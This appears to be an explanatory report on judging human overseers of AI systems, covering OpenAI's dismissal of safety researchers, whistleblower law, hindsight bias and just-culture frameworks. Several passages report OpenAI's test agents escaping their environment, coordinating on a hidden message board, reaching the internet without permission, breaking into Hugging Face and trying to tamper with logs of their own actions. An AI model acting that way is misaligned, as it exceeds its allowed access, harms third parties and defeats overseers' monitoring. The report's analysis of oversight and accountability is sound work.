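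OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust" but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI also said that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story.

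The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Balesni called the firing "pretextual" and said he was told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and that OpenAI had allowed to examine the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when.

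Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's inbox. By her account, she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. If her account is complete, she did what people are supposed to do under a protected reporting scheme. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which implies that it objected to something else, but it has not said publicly what that was.

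Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned of a chilling effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their former colleagues would be left "guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal. Korbak later said that colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. This is second-hand testimony from people with a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a measure of whether reporting at OpenAI fell. A research leader at the company replied in a staff memo that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns, and "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

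Some observers found OpenAI's silence about the details suspicious. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi wrote that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but acknowledged that a company may face legal, ethical and practical obstacles to publishing good reasons for a dismissal. The obstacles to telling the dismissed employees those reasons are weaker.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied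 that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is right, the employees were willing to report the problem, and the failure was in how executives responded.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its safety work from inside the company. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's agreement allows it to discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees and requires the parties to record formal conversations. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not pre-approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

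Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could request more.

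### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the most computationally demanding AI models. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

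Companies cannot use a contract or policy to prevent these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which addresses the Australian staff's complaint about lack of feedback. But the law does not help Ruth, because her city only uses an AI system and a family's missed rent is far below the threshold.

The EU's protection covers more workplaces. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects workers in the public and private sectors who reasonably believe that what they report is true. They can report internally or go straight to a designated authority, and the recipient must normally provide feedback within three months. Workers who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such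 as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

The protection applies only if there is an infringement to report. The EU has postponed until at least December 2027 the deployer's duty to give overseers training and authority, so an overseer who complains today that she has neither may not be reporting a breach of the Act. She might still be reporting a breach of another law, such as data protection law.

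Neither SB 53 nor the directive names private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports, so whether an employee may discuss a concern with one depends largely on the company's rules.

### Separate rules for reporting and confidentiality

The public record does not show whether OpenAI dismissed the employees for leaking information or for raising concerns. Clearer rules would make that easier to establish. A confidentiality rule should list what staff must not disclose, to whom and through which tools. A reporting rule should list who may receive a concern and protect staff who use those channels from punishment. An employer who disciplines someone for a leak can then point to a particular disclosure, and the employee can defend herself by showing that she used a permitted channel.

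Anthropic has published part of a list of information that employees should not share. When it gave METR staff access to its systems, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models), according to Hindustan Times. Employees can usually apply that rule without guessing, but some cases will be unclear, so the policy should name someone who can answer questions in writing within, say, two working days.

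The separation must also constrain employees. Someone who reports a real hazard to the safety team and also sends the model's design to a competitor should be protected for the report but not for the leak. The people whose decisions she criticised should not investigate the leak, and if the investigators find against her, they should tell her in writing which rule she broke and how.

Record-keeping is harder to settle. Disappearing messages protect secrets if someone loses a phone, but they destroy evidence that could clear an employee accused of leaking. Recording conversations preserves that evidence, but employees may be less willing to criticise their managers if they know the company will keep a copy. NASA's system avoids this by returning the strip with the reporter's name to the reporter. An AI company could use recorded channels for routine work with evaluators and a separate confidential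 channel, run by someone outside the management line, for reporting mistakes and concerns.

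## Reconstructing what the overseer could have known and done

To decide whether anyone should answer for an error, an organisation's investigators have to work out what the overseer could see at the time of the decision and what she could have done about it. They already know the outcome, which makes it hard to judge her fairly.

### The order of an investigation

1. Preserve the record. Copy the system's logs, its alerts and the messages between staff. Save each screen as the overseer saw it, including anything she would have had to scroll or click to reach. Do this before anyone repairs the system, because repairs often change the display.
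2. Build a timeline of human decisions, including decisions to do nothing, to hand over a shift or to restart a system. Start it well before the incident. For Ruth, who approved a proposal based on a misread payslip, it starts on the day her manager closed the payslip database.
3. Beside each decision, list what people knew at the time, person by person. Keep apart what was on the overseer's screen, what she could have looked up in the time she had, what a colleague knew but had not passed on, and what nobody discovered until later.
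4. List the options open to her. For each one, record whether she had the authority to take it, how long it would have taken, what it would have cost and whether it would have worked.
5. Only then judge her conduct.

Investigators should interview the overseer early, show her the saved screens in order, and ask at each one what she noticed and what she expected to happen next. If she has filed a protected report, they should leave it aside and gather their own evidence.

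Investigators also need log copies that the AI system cannot change. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) quotes METR and Redwood Research on a "large project" by OpenAI's agents to tamper with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Investigators should confirm such a claim before relying on a log to show what an overseer saw.

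### Why judgment comes last

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the result to answer as if they did not, and they still could not set it aside.

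Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision differently depending on how it turned out, even when the risks known at the time were the same. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), where students rated decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate on a heart patient. They rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient lived than when he died, although the stated risks were the same. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not count.

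Professionals also judge decisions more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm, and varied only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. Investigators could likewise judge a reviewer who approved a bad command more harshly if the data was lost than if backups restored it.

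Legal judgments show a similar pattern. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should take precautions against a flood. They told others that the flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precautions. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions, but a majority of the second group found the city negligent. A procedure designed to counteract the bias made no significant difference, so telling an investigating panel to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough.

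It is better if reviewers don't know the outcome. An investigator can prepare a file that stops at the moment of the decision and give it to experienced overseers from another team, mixed with files from similar cases that ended well. If the incident is too well known to disguise, the reviewers can still look at other occasions when staff made the same choice and nothing happened. If they find those decisions acceptable, they need a reason other than the outcome to condemn this one.

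To reduce hindsight bias, panel members who already know the outcome can write down reasons why events might have gone differently. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Faust and colleagues, 1988), neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less of this bias than colleagues who only estimated probabilities. An organisation can also ask overseers to record a rough estimate of the danger whenever they decide to let something continue, so investigators have a judgment made before the outcome.

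Outcomes are some evidence about conduct when investigators know little else, because careless decisions cause harm more often than careful ones. They become less informative as investigators learn more about the decision. Hindsight also helps people redesign a system, because they want to know which signals mattered, whether or not anyone could have recognised them at the time.

### The human decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

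Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August mentions several decisions by its staff but names no individual. The table lists those decisions and what the company has left out.

| Date | What staff saw or decided | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow | Which team this was, whom it told and whether it had instructions to report such things |
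| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop | Who received the advice, who had the power to stop the run and whether the responders knew about the May observation |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Why the leaders of this response did not know what other staff had already seen |
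| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations restarted | Who approved the restart and on what evidence |
| 19 July | Responders investigated another alert and then stopped the evaluation | What made staff treat this alert differently from the one in June |

Different people at OpenAI knew different things. The May team had seen both the message board and the internet access, and the June responders had found agents using a message board to move around the internal network. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' messages, although their own responders had identified the board eight days earlier. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until three days later.

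Sources disagree about the restart. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published three weeks later, describes the clearing of the message board as a side effect of rebuilding the service. If Fortune is right, the people who approved the restart knew about the messages and overestimated their fix, which would be a misjudgment about a known danger. If OpenAI's later account is right, they did not know the message board existed, which would be a failure to pass information on. Staff messages and meeting notes from 5 to 7 July should show which it was.

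#### What could the June responders have done?

The on-call staff may have been able to stop the run, leave it running under closer watch, ask whether anyone had seen such behaviour before, or pass the decision to someone more senior. OpenAI says only that they "advised", so they may not have had the power to stop the run. The company has since promised tools that would let responders halt evaluations quickly, which suggests that stopping one in June may have been slow or difficult. 27 June was a Saturday, so an investigator should check how many people were on duty and whether they could reach the team that had seen the board in May.

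Stopping the run might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, a stronger measure than halting one run, but agents were back on the internet the day after the evaluations restarted. A stop in June would have mattered most if it had led to a wider investigation. Acting on the May observation might have changed more, because the model behind most of the July activity went through part of its training while the message board existed.

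Before blaming the June responders, an investigator would need the alert as it appeared on their screens, their instructions on when to stop a run, and their notes on why this one could continue. It would also help to know how many other alerts they handled that day and how colleagues had resolved similar ones. An evaluation of hacking ability will often produce activity that looks like hacking, so a responder could reasonably have thought some of it was the test working as intended. The message board is harder to explain that way because the agents were not supposed to be using one.

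Almost all the published evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI. According to Forlini, the company asked METR and Redwood to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the May observation, the June advice and the 5 July response. An outside investigator would want to interview two of the safety researchers who had worked on the company's investigation and were later dismissed by OpenAI.

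#### How the story changed afterwards

OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post, published the same day, says "should have" instead. The first wording leaves open the possibility that the staff acted reasonably on what they knew, but the second implies that they, or the company, fell short of a standard that OpenAI does not spell out.

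Press coverage went further. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* presents an earlier response as a successful one. The article also claims that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the internet, although the company's report attributes that knowledge to only one internal team. Someone who read only the article might conclude that the June responders had ignored something OpenAI had known for a month, but nobody has shown that the responders had heard of it.

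California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The May and June warnings support this, as does the company's decision to run the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. But OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation, so nobody had a precedent for judging how likely it was.

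The company's knowledge of its models and test environment might make the attack foreseeable for the people who designed the tests, but not for a responder looking at one alert on a Saturday. So far the accusations target the company and its leaders. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that a Republican senator called the leadership's decisions "reckless". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's lawsuit names two OpenAI entities and 100 unidentified defendants who may be named later. No court has ruled on the suit. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

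OpenAI's tests of its newer monitoring system could also distort judgments of the staff. When the company replayed the recorded activity, the system alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI did not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these evaluations in July, and it says that when it reviewed the records, it used hindsight to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The replay supports installing the new system, but it is weak evidence of what a responder could have noticed on 27 June.

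Later overseers will have better information. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the newer system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If that person had let the run continue without good reason, holding them responsible would have been easier to justify.

### What an alert is worth

To judge whether someone should have acted on an alert, an investigator needs to know how often such alerts are right. Suppose a real problem occurs in one run in 10,000, and a monitoring tool flags 90% of runs with real problems and 1% of harmless runs. In a million runs, the tool would flag 90 of the 100 runs with real problems and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 0.9% of the 10,089 alerts that responders received would be right.

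This doesn't mean that they should ignore the alerts. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a run, and *H* the harm that a real problem would cause if the run continued. Stopping costs *C* whether or not the alert is right, and prevents *H* only if it is, which has a probability of 90/10,089. If stopping always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when:

*H* × 90/10,089 > *C*, or *H* > 112 × *C* (approximately)

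If stopping a run wastes $2,000 of computing time, a responder should stop it whenever a real problem would cause more than about $224,000 of harm. A break-in at another company could easily cause more than that, so the fact that an alert was probably false doesn't by itself excuse letting the run continue. But the responder should be judged by the harm she had reason to expect rather than the eventual loss, and she may have had no reason to think another company was at risk.

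One more fact can change whether the responder should stop the run. Suppose she can check whether agents in the run have contacted anything outside the test environment, and that they have done so in half of the real problems but only one in 200 false alarms. Of the 10,089 alerts, 45 real ones and about 50 false ones would involve outside contact. If she finds outside contact, the chance of a real problem is 45 in 95, or 47%, and she should stop the run if the harm would exceed about 2.1 times the cost of stopping. If she checks and finds none, the chance falls to about 0.45%, and the harm would have to exceed about 222 times the cost.

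For any harm between those two thresholds, whether she should stop depends on the result of the check. If the check takes ten minutes and she skips it, an investigator can fairly ask why. But if another team had the information and never passed it on, and she had no way to look it up, she had only the original 0.9% to go on. Using the 47% figure against her would hold her responsible for the other team's failure to share the information.

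The May observation may have been a fact of this kind. The June responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, but they still had to judge how dangerous it was. Knowing that agents had reached the internet in earlier runs would have given them a strong reason to stop or escalate, especially if restarting the evaluation later was easy.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with real figures. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An investigator could use this figure to estimate how often real problems occurred only if OpenAI also disclosed how many runs it had carried out. The investigator would also need to know how many of these incidents OpenAI had discovered by 27 June, since the responders could not have taken account of the others.

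### Comparing one miss with the normal rate

Anthropic's test of approval prompts showed that an overseer who misses an AI system's error may have done no worse than most people would. The testers missed more planted commands as a session went on, so an investigator should compare the overseer with people at the same point in a session.

Other recent studies measured different things, so their results don't give employers one normal miss rate to apply everywhere. The figures from the experiment with West Point cadets are shares of decisions, not of planted errors. In a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI received diagnostic advice from a language model. Doctors who received deliberate errors in half of their cases scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained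 no errors.

A single miss is much stronger evidence of carelessness if careful reviewers rarely miss the same kind of error. Suppose that one reviewer in ten is careless and that careless reviewers always miss this kind of error. If careful reviewers miss it 80% of the time, a miss raises the probability that the reviewer is careless from 10% to only about 12%. If careful reviewers miss it 5% of the time, a miss raises the probability to about 69%.

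Repeated misses can be much stronger evidence if most people catch that kind of error. Suppose a reviewer misses nine of the ten errors in a seeded test. If her peers miss 30% of such errors, the chance that an ordinary reviewer would do as badly is about 1 in 7,000. If they miss 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance is about 58%, and her record is unremarkable. Both figures assume that the misses are independent, which is unlikely if they all happened at the end of one exhausting shift.

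The best comparison for an overseer is usually her own team's results on seeded tests with the same interface, workload and type of error. None of the published studies measured on-call staff responding to alerts about AI agents. For the 27 June decision, the closest equivalent would be OpenAI's record of how often responders to earlier alerts from similar evaluations let a run continue, and how often that turned out badly.

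## Classifying the overseer's conduct

Once investigators know what an overseer saw and what she could have done about it, someone has to decide whether she made an honest error, took a risky shortcut or did something worse. The best-known methods for this come from aviation and medicine, and most of their questions about pilots, nurses and technicians also apply to overseers.

### James Reason's decision tree

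Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied accidents in hazardous industries, drew up a tree of questions in *Engineering a Safety Culture* for sorting unsafe acts by how blameworthy they are. Investigators apply the tree to one act at a time, so if an overseer ignores an alert and then writes a false log entry, they go through the tree twice.

1. **Did she intend the action, and did she intend the harm?** If she intended both, the act is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the police. If she meant to approve a command but not to cause the damage, or clicked the wrong button, the investigators go on.
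2. **Was she under the influence of alcohol or an unauthorised drug?** If so, she is highly culpable, but less so if she took the drug for a medical condition. Reason's example is a co-pilot who misheard an altitude on the way into Nairobi in 1975 and set the autopilot to a height below the ground. He had been dosing himself for a tapeworm.
3. **Was she knowingly breaking a safe operating procedure?** If she was, the investigators ask whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If it was, the act is a "possible reckless violation". If not, it is a "system-induced violation", and the fault lies more with the organisation. For a slip, the question is what she was doing when she slipped. Misreading a proposal while skipping a required check is worse than misreading it while following the procedure.
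4. **Would a comparable peer have done the same?** This is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. If a peer would have acted differently, the investigators ask whether her training, selection or experience was deficient. If it was, the error is largely blameless. If it wasn't, the error is possibly negligent.
5. **Does she have a history of unsafe acts?** A history doesn't make this error more culpable, but it may mean that she needs training, counselling or a different job.

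Reason illustrates the follow-up to the fourth question with the technician whose miswired signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained colleague would not have wired it that way, so the technician fails the substitution test. But he was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason classifies the error as system-induced.

Under this scheme, only sabotage and the dangerous use of alcohol or drugs are wholly unacceptable. Medicated impairment, possible recklessness and possible negligence form a grey area that needs careful judgment. All other conduct is blameless unless there are aggravating factors. Reason thought, based on experience and not a count, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts were blameless.

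### David Marx's three classes

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, wanted managers to judge people by the risks they chose to take. His *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) used four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. By 2007, when PSNet published *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he had reduced them to three classes.

Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that raises the risk, such as a nurse not checking a patient's identity because she is sure she knows him. Reckless behaviour is a choice to endanger others, such as driving drunk. Sophia, an online teaching site, summarises the responses from a later Marx presentation as consoling the person after human error, coaching at-risk behaviour and sanctioning reckless behaviour. After human error,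 the organisation should also change the system. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* recommends redesigning the work so that the error becomes difficult or harmless, and regards discipline as unwarranted.

At-risk behaviour differs from reckless behaviour in what the person believed: someone whose behaviour is at-risk thinks the danger is insignificant or justified, while a reckless person recognises a substantial and unjustifiable danger and goes ahead. Breaking a rule does not by itself make someone reckless. In one of Marx's 2001 scenarios, a patient complains about the bright lights, so a hospital worker labels her blood samples at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside. The worker mixes up two tubes, and the patient has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. Marx counts this as a knowing violation but not as recklessness, because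 the worker did not see a significant risk.

A standard based on belief gives overseers a reason to claim that they never thought about the danger. Investigators can check such a claim against the overseer's training record, messages and any earlier warnings. If the office had trained a reviewer on the exact kind of error she let through, it would be harder to believe that she thought the check was unnecessary.

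The three classes also leave no obvious place for an overseer who should have noticed a danger but didn't. Under Reason's tree, she would count as possibly negligent. Marx acknowledged in 2001 that negligence was the hard case. Some argue that the threat of punishment cannot deter someone who doesn't realise she is taking a risk, while others argue that it motivates people to take more care. Marx favoured letting negligent staff come forward, because he thought other industries had become safer that way. An organisation that adopts the three classes should decide in advance where such carelessness belongs.

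### The current NHS test

The English health service's "just culture guide" was based on an earlier decision tree, which drew on Reason's work. NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) has replaced the guide, which is still online (AHCS, *NHS England launch "Being Fair" tool for fair responses to safety incidents*).

Managers may use the new tool only if a review of the whole system is under way or complete and has raised concerns about one person's conduct. Someone from the patient safety team and someone from the workforce team must use it together. They then go through five tests:

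- **Substitution.** Would peers with comparable experience have acted in the same way? If not, or if the managers are unsure, did the person receive the same training as those peers and normal supervision, and have the managers considered her background?
- **Foresight.** Did an agreed protocol or accepted practice apply, and was it workable and in line with what people actually did?
- **Deliberate harm.** Is there any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm?
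- **Health.** Is there any sign of substance use or of physical or mental illness?
- **Mitigating circumstances.** Does anything else significantly excuse the person?

If peers would have done the same, or the protocol was unworkable, the managers normally go back to reviewing the system. They keep assessing the individual only if they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. If the assessment ends with no mitigating circumstances found, the individual may face extra training, supervision or discipline.

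The old guide started with deliberate harm, according to a copy that EPUT, an NHS trust in Essex, released in response to an information request. Managers who followed it would consider the rarest explanation first.

The order of the questions can also change the result. Colin, the benefits reviewer, and half his team skipped the payslips. Suppose they had time to open them. On Reason's tree, Colin knowingly broke a workable rule, so he reaches "possible reckless violation" before anyone asks about his colleagues. Under the new NHS tool, managers would first ask about his colleagues, find that the written rule did not reflect accepted practice, and probably turn to how the office was run. The NHS order is better for a rule that many people ignore, because a manager who tolerated the habit should have to explain that before anyone disciplines Colin.

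### The substitution test as a measurement

Managers often apply the substitution test by imagining what a peer would have done. James Reason suggests asking a "jury" of actual peers, and an organisation can also count their answers.

The investigator gives a file to, say, 20 people who do the same job with similar training and who don't know about the incident. The file leaves out the overseer's choice and its outcome. Each person has as long to decide as the overseer had, and writes down what to do next and why. They answer alone, because a confident colleague could sway a group.

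Suppose the overseer let an AI agent's run continue after an alert, and 17 of the 20 peers (85%) do the same. With a sample this small, the true rate among similar staff could plausibly be between 62% and 97% (a 95% confidence interval), but even the lowest figure is a majority. If the investigator had asked only five peers and four had let the run continue, the interval would be 28% to 99%, which is too wide to be of much use.

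The 17 answers mean that the organisation should not blame her for the decision or treat the three peers who stopped the run as proof that she could have done better. The three peers' reasons are still worth reading, because if they all mention the same line in the alert, the organisation can make that line more prominent and teach people what it means. The organisation also now knows that most of its responders would probably let the next such run continue. If it changes nothing, the managers who received the result will bear more responsibility than the next responder.

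The count probably understates how many people would make the same choice on shift, because peers reviewing a test file are rested and expect trouble. It could also overstate the number if they guess the purpose of the test and protect a colleague.

#### How many peers are enough?

The published versions of the test set different thresholds. Johnston asks whether a substitute would be likely to behave differently, so the result depends on what the majority would do. The NHS tool also uses "would" when it refers to peers' actions. But in his instructions for the tree, Reason asks whether a competent peer "could" have made the same error, and the *Decision making chart* from Traficom, Finland's transport regulator, also uses "could". If five of the 20 peers let the run continue, the overseer passes the "could" version and fails the "would" version. The organisation should therefore choose a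 threshold before it counts the peers' decisions.

Asking whether peers would have done the same suits deliberate decisions, such as whether to stop a run. It doesn't suit slips, because careful people make them too, but rarely. If careful reviewers click the wrong button once in 200 times, there is a 90% chance that none of 20 peers will do it in a single trial. An organisation that classed the slip as negligent because no peer repeated it would be punishing someone for bad luck. To judge slips, it needs an error rate measured over many actions, which seeded tests can provide.

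#### When everyone does the unsafe thing

Suppose the instructions tell responders to check whether an agent has contacted anything outside the test environment, and 17 of the 20 peers skip the check because nobody on the team does it. The overseer passes the substitution test, but the practice is still dangerous. *Unsafe at any AUC* discusses this as "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way NASA came to overlook known risks before the Challenger disaster.

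The overseer and her colleagues are usually all engaging in at-risk behaviour here, so it makes little sense to coach only the one whose run went wrong. Marx gives the example of hand washing. Everyone would call a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing before an operation, but he estimates that doctors on their rounds meet hand-washing standards only about half the time, and their hospitals accept it. Marx thinks an organisation can make such a practice unacceptable by teaching people about the risk and then acting on every breach. If it only sends a letter, staff will notice that nothing happens and return to their old habits.

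An AI deployer could announce a date after which it will enforce the check, make sure responders have time to do it, and repeat the test a few months later. Someone who skips the check after that date could no longer rely on the old count.

Giving the file to responders at another site also helps. If only four of 20 there let the run continue, the habit is local, and the investigator should look at how the first team learned its job. That result doesn't make the overseer culpable, just as the existence of better-trained technicians didn't make the Clapham technician culpable.

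### Four oversight errors

**Missing one bad action among hundreds.** An overseer reads each of 300 actions by a coding agent and approves one that deletes a customer's records. This is human error, because she broke no rule and most people in Anthropic's approval test also let a planted danger through. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing every small action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and that people should put more effort into setting its limits beforehand. If they are right, her miss is partly a result of being given the wrong task.

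**Approving in bulk to meet a quota.** A reviewer's written instructions require her to read every proposal, but she has a quota of 400 a day, so she approves the last hundred unread. She knows she is breaking the rule, but nobody could follow it and meet the quota. On Reason's tree, this is a system-induced violation. In Marx's terms, it is at-risk behaviour if she thinks the unread proposals are probably fine. Coaching her would achieve little unless her manager also changed the quota.

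A human monitor mutes an alert that has gone off wrongly 60 times in one night, although a written rule forbids muting it. This is at-risk behaviour, because she believed that the alert was faulty and that muting it was safe. The rule was clear, though, so an investigator following Reason would have to ask whether she could have obeyed it, for example by calling an engineer to fix the alert. If she could have called one and didn't bother, her case is worse than that of the reviewer with the impossible quota.

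A reviewer falsifies a record when she enters a colleague's initials in place of the second check required before a system acts. In an almost identical scenario from Marx (2001), a laboratory worker who disliked her supervisor forged another colleague's initials to avoid asking the supervisor for a second check on a unit of blood. The blood was correct and nobody was harmed, but Marx classes the act as reckless because she knew why the check existed. WTCS's *Culture of Safety*, a chapter of nursing teaching material, gives falsifying a record as an example of gross misconduct. If most of the reviewer's peers did the same, that would not excuse her much, though it would indicate a serious problem in the office.

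One extra fact can move each of these cases to a different class:

| Error | Extra fact | New class |
|---|---|---|
| Missing one bad action | The log shows that she approved the previous 100 actions in two minutes | At-risk behaviour |
| Approving in bulk | She could have stopped at any time without penalty, and knew that the system had been cutting off payments wrongly since that morning | Reckless behaviour |
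| Switching off an alert | An hour earlier, a colleague told her that an agent had reached the internet | Reckless behaviour |
| Switching off an alert | The alert window covered the stop button, and she closed it to halt the run | Justified departure from the rule |
| Falsifying a record | The form filled in her colleague's initials automatically, and she didn't notice | Human error |

Four of the five facts concern what the overseer knew or was able to do.

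### Who gets to draw the line?

Sidney Dekker (2009), in *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?*, objects that all such schemes treat culpability as something investigators find in an act, when people actually assign it afterwards. He thinks the questions in Reason's tree only shift the argument to other judgments, since someone still has to decide what counts as proof of intent. Calling a departure from procedure a "violation" already assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong. Training that looks deficient to one person may look above the industry standard to another.

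Dekker describes a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where prosecutors charged him with manslaughter after three patients died during or soon after his operations. The deaths could equally have led to questions about how the country admits foreign surgeons, or why he had only medical students to help him. Each description of the deaths leads to a different remedy, so whoever chooses the description has a good deal of power. Dekker also warns that a regulator that contributed to an accident may have an interest in prosecuting an individual. An AI company has the same conflict of interest if the managers who set an overseer's workload also classify her mistake.

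There is some evidence for his worry in Marx's own work. Marx's firm told hospital staff about the same failure to wash hands, once by a nurse and once by a doctor, and they had "radically different views" of what accountability should look like in the two cases. NHS England hoped that its old guide would reduce unconscious bias, and compared it to some hospitals' efforts to reduce disproportionate discipline of black and minority ethnic staff.

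Dekker is right that classification is a judgment, but he accepts that people can make such judgments, and some are better supported than others. Whether initials were forged, for example, does not depend on who describes them. His argument mainly supports taking the decision away from people with a stake in it. He recommends a safety department outside the line of management, and he would involve experienced peers and the person being judged. The NHS rule that two departments use the tool together goes a small way toward this. A counted substitution test goes further, although whoever writes the file can still influence the answers by leaving things out. The overseer should therefore be able to read the file and add to it before the peers see it.

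Dekker would go further and abolish suspensions and financial penalties after an incident. That is hard to reconcile with punishing the reviewer who forged the initials, unless a separate body, such as a professional board, handles her case.

### Would two investigators agree?

Even impartial investigators may classify the same act differently. Marx's 2001 labels overlap; for example, he applies both "human error" and "negligence" to a worker who picks up the wrong unit of blood after an interruption. The number of classes has also changed. According to Patient Safety Solutions, Marx described five behaviours in 2019.

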